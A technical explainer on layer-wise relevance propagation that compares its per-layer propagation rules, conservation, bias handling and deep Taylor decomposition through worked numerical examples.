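# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: choosing a rule for each layer, and what the choice does to attribution quality

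## How LRP passes a prediction back to the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single predictions of a trained neural network. It takes the network's score for one output, such as the class "rooster", and works backwards one layer at a time to divide that score among the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each pixel's share is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in their 2015 PLOS ONE paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and researchers have since applied it to data including text, brain recordings and tissue slides.

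LRP is more a framework than a single algorithm. At every layer, the user must choose a propagation rule, which is a formula for dividing the relevance. Different rules can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Many practitioners now use different rules at different depths of the network, a combination called a composite.

### Networks, logits and attribution maps

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons, each of which holds a number, its activation. A neuron j takes the activations a_i of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, adds up the products together with a constant b_j (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the total:

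z_ij = a_i · w_ij  z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j  a_j = g(z_j)

The product z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and nearly everything in LRP depends on it. Training sets the weights and biases, and LRP does not change them. In most of the networks discussed here, g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), g(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

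In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below, and each connection has its own weight. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input only from a small patch, and all patches share the same set of weights, so the layer detects the same patterns across the whole image. Both kinds of layer compute weighted sums, so the formulas below apply to both. Image classifiers often have many convolutional layers near the input and a few fully connected layers at the top. VGG-16, which recurs throughout the LRP literature, has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and takes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

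The top layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. A softmax function then usually turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. LRP normally starts from the logit because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all classes. The probability of "rooster", for example, can rise merely because the logit for "hen" fell. Bach and colleagues left the softmax out when they explained their digit classifiers, and the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also describes starting from the logit.

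LRP produces an attribution map, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define as the attributions of all input features arranged in the shape of the input. Drawn as a heatmap, it usually shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish LRP from sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by the squared derivative of the output. Sensitivity analysis addresses what would make an image more or less a car, while LRP addresses the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

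In a linear model, f(x) = Σ_p x_p w_p, each input's relevance can be read directly from its term in the sum, R_p = x_p w_p, as Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Sensitivity analysis instead gives w_p², which is the same whether or not the feature is present in the image. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as the generalisation of the x_p w_p decomposition to nonlinear models. LRP works layer by layer because each layer of a deep network comes close to having such a list of terms, although the network as a whole does not have one.

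### The backward pass

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network forward on the input and store the activations of every layer.
2. Choose the output neuron to explain. Set its relevance to its logit, and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.
3. For each neuron j that has relevance R_j, split R_j into messages, one for each neuron i that fed into j.
4. Add up the messages that arrive at each neuron i. The sum is R_i.
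5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down, until the inputs have their relevance.

LRP can explain any class, not only the one the network predicted. To explain another class, one keeps the stored activations and starts again from step 2. This takes little computation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports about 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, against 2.4 for a method that covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each patch.

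All the freedom is in step 3. The basic rule, LRP-0, splits R_j in proportion to the contributions that neuron j received in the forward pass:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

The fraction is the share of j's input that came from i, and the outer sum is step 4. The nonlinear function g does not appear because its effect is already in the stored activations. Bach and colleagues observe that once R_j is known, the choice of g no longer affects how R_j is divided.

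Relevance neither appears nor disappears on the way down. Summing the formula over i and exchanging the order of the sums gives

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j
  = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) = Σ_j R_j

since the bracket equals one for every j (provided its denominator is not zero). This is the conservation property. It holds from each layer to the next and therefore from the logit to the inputs. Montavon and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, by which whatever flows into a node of a circuit also flows out.

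As an example, suppose a small network has three inputs, with values 2, 1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons, A and B, without biases. The weights into A are 2, −1 and 1, and the weights into B are 0.5, 2 and −1. The weighted sums are 4 for A and 2 for B, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because they are positive. The logit is twice A's output minus B's output, or 8 − 2 = 6. A's relevance is its contribution to the logit, 8, and B's is −2. Applying LRP-0 once more passes these relevances down to the inputs.

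| Input | Value | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Message from A | Message from B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 | 8 | −2 | 6 |

### Negative relevance

Input 2 has a relevance of −4, which means that it counted against the class. It lowered A, a unit that raised the logit, and it raised B, a unit that lowered the logit. Input 3 lowered B, and since B worked against the class, the two minus signs cancel and the message from B is positive. In general, a message has the opposite sign to the relevance being passed back whenever the contribution z_ij has the opposite sign to the total it was part of.

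Under LRP-0, an input of exactly zero contributes nothing to any neuron and always gets zero relevance, so how the data encode empty space affects the map. Bach and colleagues scaled the pixels in their images of handwritten digits from −1 (white) to 1 (black), which is why blank areas could receive relevance. When they explained the class "4" for an image of a 4, the blank gap at the top of the digit received strong positive relevance. When they explained the class "9" for the same image, the gap received negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there.

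### What biases do

Biases spoil the exact conservation, and how they do so depends on a detail of implementation. The formula above has only the contributions in its denominator. Bach and colleagues, in their version for multilayer networks, divide by the full total z_j, bias included, and so do Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. The messages from neuron j then sum to

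R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

and the rest stays with the bias. One can picture the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, which takes its share like any other but has nothing below it to pass the share on to.

Suppose that neuron A in the example has a bias of 1. Its total becomes 5, the logit becomes 8, and A's relevance becomes 10. The three inputs receive 4/5, −1/5 and 1/5 of that relevance, which adds up to 8, and the bias absorbs the other 2. The input relevances are still 7, −4 and 3, but they now sum to 6 while the logit is 8. A negative bias in effect injects relevance. With a bias of −2, the logit is only 2, but the input relevances still sum to 6. Bach and colleagues mention that the bias's share can be redistributed to the inputs. One way to do this is to leave the bias out of the denominator. With the bias of 1, the inputs then get 9, −4.5 and 3.5, which sum to 8.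 Neither treatment is obviously right, since letting the bias absorb relevance shows that part of the score came from no input, while redistributing its share preserves the total.

### Gradient × input

The usual yardstick for LRP is a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the explained output f with respect to it:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Ancona and colleagues trace gradient × input to Shrikumar and others, who proposed it in 2016 to make attribution maps sharper. Koenen and Wright derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the network with a straight line at the actual input and extends that line to an input of zeros. The derivation drops the approximation error and the network's output at zero. It also implicitly uses the all-zero input as the baseline, and Koenen and Wright warn that this input is not necessarily neutral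 for the prediction.

In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP-0 applied in every layer gives exactly the same map as gradient × input, if the denominator includes the bias. The proof goes down one layer at a time. Suppose that every neuron j in some layer has R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j, which is true at the top, where the relevance of the explained output is the logit itself. An active ReLU neuron has a_j = z_j, so R_j / z_j is just ∂f/∂a_j, and LRP-0 gives

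R_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij · (R_j / z_j) = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · ∂f/∂a_j = a_i · ∂f/∂a_i

with the sums running over the active neurons. Inactive neurons have no relevance and no gradient, and drop out on both sides. The small network above confirms it: its logit works out as 3.5 x_1 − 4 x_2 + 3 x_3, and multiplying these derivatives by the inputs 2, 1 and 1 gives 7, −4 and 3 again.

Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for any nonlinearity g, LRP-0 with a small stabilising constant in the denominator is equivalent to gradient × input with the derivative of g replaced by the ratio g(z)/z. The ratio equals the derivative for ReLU, but for functions that are not zero at zero, such as the sigmoid, it can become very large when z is close to zero. In their tests, the resulting maps for such functions were not meaningful.

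Because of this identity, LRP-0 can be computed on linear layers through the gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends this because it involves no division, so no denominator has to be stabilized against values near zero. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input sums exactly to the output, so it satisfies conservation just as LRP-0 does. In such a network, any advantage of LRP over gradient × input must therefore come from rules other than LRP-0.

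### Conservation leaves the split open

Conservation fixes only the total relevance, so it doesn't by itself make an LRP map correct. In the example, neuron A had a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 4, −1 and 1 from its inputs. LRP-0 assigns those inputs relevances of 8, −2 and 2. Assigning 8/3 to each input would also conserve relevance, but it wouldn't take the contributions into account.

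Bach and colleagues make the point with a more plausible rule, which divides relevance by the absolute size of the contributions. For neuron A it gives about 5.3, 1.3 and 1.3. The total is right, but every input's score has the same sign as the output, even for the input whose contribution had the opposite sign. They call this unrealistic for many classification problems. Conservation also doesn't limit the size of the scores. If a neuron receives 10 and −9.9, its total is 0.1, and LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99.

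For this reason, Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can meet, and leave the choice among them to the user or to later work. They also suggest that when a neuron's relevance and total are both positive, a larger positive contribution should not receive a smaller share. This further constraint rules out some perverse splits but still allows many others. Samek and colleagues (2016) add that a good decomposition also depends on the ratio of positive to negative scores and on how a pixel's score relates to its actual effect on the output, neither of which conservation determines.

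Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and others with a pre-2015 version of propagating scores backwards, designed for hierarchical networks. Early users of LRP applied one rule at every layer. Bach and colleagues used LRP-0 throughout for their main digit maps. For a larger network trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet challenge, they drew each map with a single rule and showed the results side by side: LRP-0 with a stabilising constant of 0.01, the same with a constant of 100, and a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In 2016, Samek and colleagues recommended one setting of this last rule for a wide range of networks, partly because the heatmaps looked good, but they also concluded that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still uses one stabilised rule at every layer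 of a small ReLU network, and notes that the resulting scores resemble gradient × input, as expected from the identity above.

Later practice for deep image networks was to combine different rules across layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue slides, is a typical example. It uses a stabilised LRP-0 in the fully connected layer and the rule with separate positive and negative parts in the convolutional layers. Such combinations were already common when Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) made the first attempt to measure their effect on the maps, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*.

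## The propagation rules and how each splits relevance

The propagation rules below apply to fully connected and convolutional layers, and a single neuron can show how they differ. Suppose a ReLU neuron has no bias and three inputs, with activations of 2, 3 and 1 and weights of 2, −1 and 1. The inputs contribute 4, −3 and 1, which add up to 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, LRP-0 sends back messages of 4, −3 and 1, equal to the contributions.

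To compare the rules, let P_j be the sum of neuron j's positive contributions, here 5, and N_j the sum of the absolute values of its negative contributions, here 3. The neuron's total is z_j = P_j − N_j. Under LRP-0, the positive contributions together receive P_j / z_j = 2.5 times the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones together receive −N_j / z_j = −1.5 times. Both factors become very large in magnitude when P_j and N_j nearly cancel, as in the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −9.9. Most of the other rules limit these factors.

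The formulas give the message R_i←j from neuron j to input i.

### LRP-ε

LRP-ε adds a small positive constant to the size of the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The sign function gives the constant the same sign as the total, so adding it always moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.5, the example neuron's denominator is 2.5 and the messages are 3.2, −2.4 and 0.8. They sum to 1.6, and the remaining 0.4 reaches no input. In general, a neuron passes on a fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance, so LRP-ε approximately conserves relevance when ε is small compared with the totals. Negative contributions still receive relevance of the opposite sign to R_j / z_j, and the rule can be used with inputs of any sign.

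Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe ε as a way to reduce the effect of weak and noisy contributions, and Koenen and Wright add that only the most salient relevance survives as ε grows. In the formula, ε shrinks all messages from one neuron by the same factor, so the ranking of that neuron's inputs stays the same. The factor depends on the neuron's total, so the selection takes place between neurons. With ε = 1, a neuron with a total of 10 passes on 91% of its relevance and one with a total of 0.1 passes on 9%. A large ε therefore suppresses neurons whose totals are close to zero, either because their contributions were weak or because strong contributions cancelled. The neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9, for example, sends back about 9.1 and −9.0 with ε = 1, instead of 100 and −99.

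The effect depends on the ratio of ε to the totals, so the same value can be large in one network and negligible in another. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* set ε to 1 in its classification layer. An example in *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, a guide to the LRP software library Zennit, uses 0.000001 for fully connected layers, which does little more than prevent division by zero. Zennit's other rules have a similar constant, called a stabilizer because its purpose is different. An implementation must also handle totals of exactly zero, for which the usual sign function returns zero and the formula still fails. One of the library's examples treats zero as positive. It also raises denominators smaller than 0.001 to that size and leaves the rest unchanged, so that most neurons lose no relevance.

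### LRP-αβ and the z+ rule

LRP-αβ splits relevance over the positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / P_j − β · z_ij⁻ / N_j) · R_j  with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_ij⁻ is the size of the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. The rule divides α times the neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and −β times that relevance among the negative ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, known as α2β1, the example gives relevances of 3.2, −2 and 0.8.

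LRP-0 fits the same formula if α and β are set separately for each neuron, as α = P_j / z_j and β = N_j / z_j. LRP-αβ fixes both values for the whole layer. Under α2β1, the absolute values of the messages always sum to three times the absolute value of the neuron's relevance, however strongly the contributions cancel. In the neuron with contributions 10 and −9.9, they receive 2 and −1 times its relevance. However, the split no longer reflects the combined strength of the negative contributions, which together receive −1 times the relevance even if they barely lowered the total.

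The condition α − β = 1 ensures conservation only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. A neuron with a relevance of 5 and contributions of 4 and 1 has no negative contributions, so no input receives the negative share. Under α2β1, its messages are 8 and 2, which total 10, twice its relevance.

Montavon and colleagues reported in 2017 that a β above zero made the heatmaps of image classifiers sparser. They found that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, a network with eight layers, and that α = 1 with β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. They advised starting with β = 0 and switching to α2β1 if the heatmap was too diffuse or the user needed negative relevance.

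With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula becomes the z+ rule:

R_i←j = z_ij⁺ / P_j · R_j

In the example, the z+ rule gives 1.6, 0 and 0.4. Inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance, so input 2 appears irrelevant even though it lowered the total by 3. The rule conserves relevance whenever a neuron has at least one positive contribution, as every active ReLU neuron without a bias does. All messages have the same sign as R_j, so if every layer uses the z+ rule, the map for a positive logit has no negative values.

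Montavon et al. note that Excitation Backprop, an explanation method by Zhang et al., uses the same formula as the z+ rule. For non-negative activations, both methods multiply each activation by the positive part of its weight and divide by the sum of these products. The resulting shares are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as probabilities for choosing one input of the neuron. Since the z+ rule is linear in R_j, starting the backward pass from 1 instead of the logit changes only the scale of the map.

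### Two conventions for β

Papers on LRP write the αβ rule in two ways. Montavon and colleagues subtract the negative part and require α − β = 1, as above. Kohlbrenner and colleagues and Koenen and Wright add it and require α + β = 1:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / P_j + β · z_ij⁻ / N_j) · R_j  with α + β = 1

In the second formula, β has the opposite sign, so α2β1 means α = 2 and β = −1. The conventions are easy to mix up, and doing so changes the map a great deal. Entering α = 2 and β = 1 in the second formula produces messages of 3.2, 2 and 0.8 for the example neuron. These messages sum to 6 and give the negative contribution positive relevance.

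The second convention also permits settings that the first excludes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the messages are 0.8, 1 and 0.2. Relevance is conserved, but the input that lowered the neuron's total gets the largest share. This report uses the first convention.

### When the total is negative

LRP-αβ works as intended only if the neuron's total is positive. ReLU layers meet this condition, since inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. But the logits do not go through a ReLU, so they can be negative.

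Suppose the example neuron is a logit and all its weights have the opposite sign. Its contributions are −4, 3 and −1, and its total and relevance are both −2. LRP-0 gives −4, 3 and −1, which correctly shows that only input 2 supported the class. α2β1 gives 1.6, −4 and 0.4, so every sign is the reverse of the LRP-0 result. The z+ rule gives 0, −2 and 0, so it assigns all the negative relevance to input 2, the only input that supported the class.

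The reversal happens because LRP-αβ always gives positive contributions relevance of the same sign as R_j. When the total is negative, positive contributions oppose it and should receive the opposite sign to R_j. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that a negative total can invert every relevance score in the lower layers. Negative relevance alone does not cause this reversal. If the original neuron, with its total of 2, had a relevance of −2, α2β1 would give −3.2, 2 and −0.8, which have the same signs as the LRP-0 messages.

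### LRP-γ

LRP-γ keeps all contributions together but enlarges the positive weights first:

R_i←j = a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i′ a_i′ (w_i′j + γ w_i′j⁺) · R_j

Here w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the positive weights double. The example's contributions become 8, −3 and 2, which total 7, and the messages are 2.29, −0.86 and 0.57. Negative contributions still receive negative relevance from a neuron with positive relevance, but its magnitude is smaller than under LRP-0. The rule conserves relevance if there are no biases.

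For non-negative activations, a positive weight always makes a positive contribution, and the denominator simplifies to z_j + γ P_j. The messages are then

(1 + γ) z_ij / (z_j + γ P_j) · R_j  for positive contributions
z_ij / (z_j + γ P_j) · R_j  for negative contributions

Setting γ to zero gives LRP-0. As γ grows without limit, the first expression approaches z_ij / P_j · R_j and the second approaches zero, which gives the z+ rule. The table shows how the example changes between LRP-0 and the z+ rule.

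| γ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.08 | −1.85 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2.29 | −0.86 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.69 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| ∞ (z+ rule) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

Unlike LRP-αβ, LRP-γ lets the share of the negative contributions depend on their strength, but it still limits the effect of cancellation. In an active ReLU neuron without a bias, N_j is smaller than P_j, so the sizes of the messages sum to less than (2 + γ) / γ times the size of the neuron's relevance. The limit is 3 times for γ = 1 and 9 times for γ = 0.25. With γ = 1, the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9 sends back 1.98 and −0.98.

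Samek and colleagues write that LRP-γ also smooths the gradient. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, relevance follows the gradient, and a neuron's weights enter the gradient at full strength as soon as its total rises above zero. LRP-γ multiplies the enlarged weights by z_j / (z_j + γ P_j). This factor is close to zero for a neuron that has just become active and grows with the neuron's total, so the map changes gradually when a tiny change in the input switches the neuron on.

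They recommend the rule for the lower convolutional layers. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) instead lists it for the upper layers, without giving a reason.

LRP-γ in this form needs non-negative activations and a positive total. If an activation is negative, a positive weight makes a negative contribution, and the rule enlarges that instead of a positive one. A negative total can be worse. For the logit with contributions of −4, 3 and −1, the enlarged total is −2 + 3γ. At γ = 2/3 this is zero, so the formula divides by zero. At γ = 1 the messages are 8, −12 and 2. They sum to the correct −2, but all three have the wrong sign, and the first two are far larger in magnitude than the relevance being split.

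### Rules for the input layer

ReLU activations are never negative, but the network's inputs can be. Image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from the pixels, which makes dark pixels negative. The z+ rule then becomes ambiguous, because Montavon and colleagues separate positive from negative weights, while Kohlbrenner and colleagues separate positive from negative contributions. For example, if two inputs of −1 and 2 have weights of −2 and 1, both contributions are 2. The version based on contributions therefore gives each input half the relevance, while the version based on weights gives it all to the second input.

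Three further rules avoid this problem. Practitioners use them for the layer next to the input, and sometimes use the flat rule for several layers. Montavon and colleagues list the first two below as results of deep Taylor decomposition, the theory discussed in the next section.

The w² rule is for inputs that can take any real value. It splits relevance by the squares of the weights:

R_i←j = w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j² · R_j

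The squares in the example are 4, 1 and 1, and the messages are 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33. The input values don't affect the messages. In a convolutional layer, where all patches share weights, each filter therefore spreads its relevance over every patch in the same pattern.

The z^B rule is for inputs with known bounds, such as pixels. If input i lies between a lower bound l_i ≤ 0 and an upper bound h_i ≥ 0, the rule is

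R_i←j = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j − l_i′ w_i′j⁺ − h_i′ w_i′j⁻) · R_j

where w_ij⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The numerator is easier to read one case at a time. For a positive weight it equals w_ij (x_i − l_i), and for a negative weight it equals |w_ij| (h_i − x_i). In both cases it measures how much more the input adds to the neuron's total than it would at its least favourable value.

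With bounds of −1 and 4, input 1 is 3 above its lower bound and has a weight of 2, which gives 6. Input 2 is 1 below its upper bound, which gives 1, and input 3 gives 2. The messages are 1.33, 0.22 and 0.44. Input 2 receives a positive share because it lowered the total by only 3 when it could have lowered it by 4.

The bounds must match the values of black and white that the network receives, after any rescaling of the pixels. In Zennit, the user supplies both bounds in the shape of the input. If the upper bound in the example were 2, input 2 would lie outside it and receive a negative share, −0.29. The choice of bounds affects the split even when every input lies within them. With very wide bounds symmetric about zero, the input values hardly matter, and the z^B rule approaches a split in proportion to the absolute weights, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in the example.

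The flat rule ignores both the inputs and the weights. It divides relevance equally among the n_j inputs of neuron j:

R_i←j = R_j / n_j

Each input in the example receives 0.67. In a convolutional layer, the rule spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its patch, so the map shows which regions mattered to the neurons above but no finer detail. Shifting all pixel values by a constant doesn't affect the split. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the rule is unsuitable for fully connected layers. Every neuron in such a layer has the same inputs, so every input receives the same relevance.

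All three input-layer rules conserve relevance, provided that the z^B rule's bounds hold and its denominator is not zero. They also give each input either a share with the same sign as R_j or no share. A pixel can therefore receive negative relevance only from neurons whose own relevance is negative. Sarpong and Commey note that under some LRP rules an input with no influence on the output can receive relevance. The flat rule is the simplest example, since it gives an input whose weights are all zero as much relevance as any other input in the patch.

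### Biases and computation

The share of a neuron's relevance that its bias takes depends on the rule. Koenen and Wright add a positive bias to P_j and a negative one to N_j in LRP-αβ. Samek and colleagues treat the bias in LRP-γ as an extra weight, which γ enlarges if it is positive. If the example neuron had a bias of 1, its inputs would together receive 67% of its relevance under LRP-0, 78% under LRP-γ with γ = 1, and 83% under the z+ rule. Zennit can set the biases to zero during the backward pass, so that the inputs receive all the relevance.

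Most of the rules need little new code. Montavon and colleagues compute the z+ rule for a layer in four steps:

1. Run the layer forward on its stored activations, with negative weights and biases set to zero.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by the result.
3. Send these quotients backwards through the same modified layer, as if computing a gradient.
4. Multiply what arrives at each input by its activation.

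In step 1, LRP-γ uses the enlarged weights, while LRP-ε uses the original weights and adds ε to the magnitude of the result. The w² and flat rules both replace the activations with ones. The w² rule also squares the weights, and the flat rule replaces them with ones. LRP-αβ needs one run for each sign, and the z^B rule combines three runs, one for the inputs and one for each of the two bounds. The same procedure works for convolutional layers because deep learning libraries already have fast forward and backward routines for convolutions.

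### The example neuron under every rule

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total | Inputs assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 | any |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | any |
| LRP-αβ, α2β1 | 3.2 | −2 | 0.8 | 2 | non-negative |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.29 | −0.86 | 0.57 | 2 | non-negative |
| z+ | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | non-negative |
| w² | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 | any real value |
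| z^B, bounds −1 and 4 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 2 | within the bounds |
| Flat | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | any |

The first five rules all give input 1 four times as much relevance as input 3, because they split relevance among positive contributions in proportion to their size. The relevance they give input 2 ranges from −3 to 0.

Removing inputs one at a time does not show which rule is right. Setting input 2 to zero raises the neuron's output from 2 to 5, and setting input 3 to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. Both changes match the relevances LRP-0 assigns, −3 and 1. But setting input 1 to zero lowers the output by only 2, because the ReLU stops it at zero, while LRP-0 assigns that input a relevance of 4. The three effects, 2, −3 and 1, sum to zero, so no rule that conserves the neuron's relevance of 2 can reproduce all of them.

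## Whether deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rules

Bach and colleagues left the choice of rule open, and early users often chose one by looking at the heatmaps. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive the rule instead in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, published in Pattern Recognition in 2017. Deep Taylor decomposition treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below and approximates that function with a first-order Taylor expansion, whose terms become the messages.

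### From one expansion to many

In principle, a single Taylor expansion could explain the whole network. It needs a root point, which is an input x̃ where the explained output f is zero. To first order,

f(x) ≈ Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

and each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel. A good root point lacks the object but otherwise resembles the image. Montavon and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a building and a copy in which only the building is blurred.

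For a deep network, finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may fail, and the expansion leaves out higher-order terms. When Montavon and colleagues tried it on a small network that detected one handwritten digit beside a distracting one, the maps lost a large fraction of the relevance. They therefore expand one neuron at a time. The argument has four premises:

1. The relevance of neuron j is its activation times a positive constant, R_j = a_j · c_j.
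2. This function has a root point ã among the activations that the layer below can produce.
3. A first-order expansion at ã accounts for all of R_j.
4. Once the messages are added up, the relevance of each neuron i below also has the form a_i · c_i, so the procedure can continue downwards.

### The z+ rule for one neuron

For a ReLU neuron, the first premise gives

R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j) · c_j

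This is another ReLU neuron, with its weights and bias multiplied by c_j. Its slope with respect to a_i is w_ij c_j everywhere it is active, so a Taylor expansion at the point where it switches off has no higher-order terms.

Many points satisfy Σ_i ã_i w_ij + b_j = 0. To pick one, start at the actual activations and move against some direction v until the total z_j (here including the bias) has fallen to zero:

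ã_i = a_i − t · v_i  with t = z_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

The message to input i is the slope times the distance that this input moved. Since z_j c_j = R_j,

R_i←j = w_ij c_j · t v_i = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j) · R_j

ReLU activations are never negative, so the root should not have negative values either. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights means setting v_i = a_i for those inputs and v_i = 0 for the rest. If the bias is zero or negative, shrinking those inputs all the way to zero would bring the total to zero or below, so there must be a root on the way. With this v, the formula above becomes the z+ rule.

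The example neuron of the previous section had activations of 2, 3 and 1 and weights of 2, −1 and 1. Its contributions summed to 2, which was also its relevance. Shrinking inputs 1 and 3 by 40%, to 1.2 and 0.6, changes the contributions to 2.4, −3 and 0.6, which sum to zero. Input 1 changed by 0.8 and has a weight of 2, so it receives a relevance of 1.6. Input 3 changed by 0.4 and has a weight of 1, so it receives 0.4. Input 2 did not change, so it receives nothing.

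Other directions give other rules:

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Distance from (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1, 1) | (1.33, 3.33, 0.67) | 0.82 |
| z^B, bounds −1 and 4 | (3, −1, 2) | (1.33, 3.22, 0.56) | 0.83 |
| z+ | (2, 0, 1) | (1.2, 3, 0.6) | 0.89 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (4, 3, 2) | (0.86, 2.14, 0.43) | 1.54 |
| LRP-0 | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 3.74 |

The w² rule moves the inputs along the weight vector, which is the shortest way to a root. The z^B rule moves each input towards its least favourable bound. LRP-0 shrinks all inputs towards zero at the same rate, and LRP-γ shrinks those with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast as the others.

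### How much the root point leaves open

Montavon and colleagues choose among the w², z+ and z^B directions according to the range of the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, they prove that the three resulting rules produce what they call consistent maps, which conserve relevance and contain no negative relevance.

The requirement that relevance be non-negative excludes LRP-0. The input range would allow it, since a path towards zero stays inside the range that each of the three rules assumes. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that requiring non-negative relevance assumes a model without contradictory evidence. A user who wants to see which inputs counted against a class has no reason to accept that assumption.

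Choosing the nearest root wouldn't give the z+ rule either. In the example, the nearest root is the one for the w² rule, and it has no negative values. Montavon and colleagues restrict the search to a line segment because the nearest root within a limited range can be hard to find.

Almost any split has a root point, so choosing a root amounts to choosing a split. If no weight is zero, the direction v_i = s_i / w_ij reproduces any shares s_i that sum to one. For example, a rule could give all the relevance to input 2, the only input that lowered the neuron's total. Its root is (2, 5, 1), because raising input 2 from 3 to 5 also switches the neuron off. This root has no negative values and is closer than LRP-0's root, and the split is consistent.

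### Carrying the argument across layers

The fourth premise is the one that makes the decomposition deep. After the z+ rule, the relevance of neuron i is a_i · c_i with

c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ · (z_j / P_j) · c_j

where the sum runs over the active neurons j. This factor is not a constant, because z_j and P_j both depend on the activations, including a_i itself. Samek and colleagues argue that it is nearly constant because two nested sums dilute the influence of a_i. The argument is plausible when a layer has many inputs of similar strength. In a network without biases, the factor also stays the same if all activations in the layer grow or shrink in proportion.

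The premise is much weaker when one input is large or the contributions nearly cancel. In the example, with c_j = 1, the factor for input 1 is 2 · 2/5 = 0.8. If input 1 falls from 2 to 1.5 while the others stay the same, the factor drops to 0.5. When input 1 reaches 1, the neuron above switches off and the factor is zero. But the next expansion uses a constant factor of 0.8 all the way to a root where input 1 is zero.

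After LRP-0, the corresponding factor is Σ_j w_ij c_j, which is the gradient in a ReLU network. It is exactly constant as long as no neuron switches on or off, but it can be negative. If a composite uses LRP-0 in the upper layers and the z+ rule below, the expansion still works at the boundary, but the map is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

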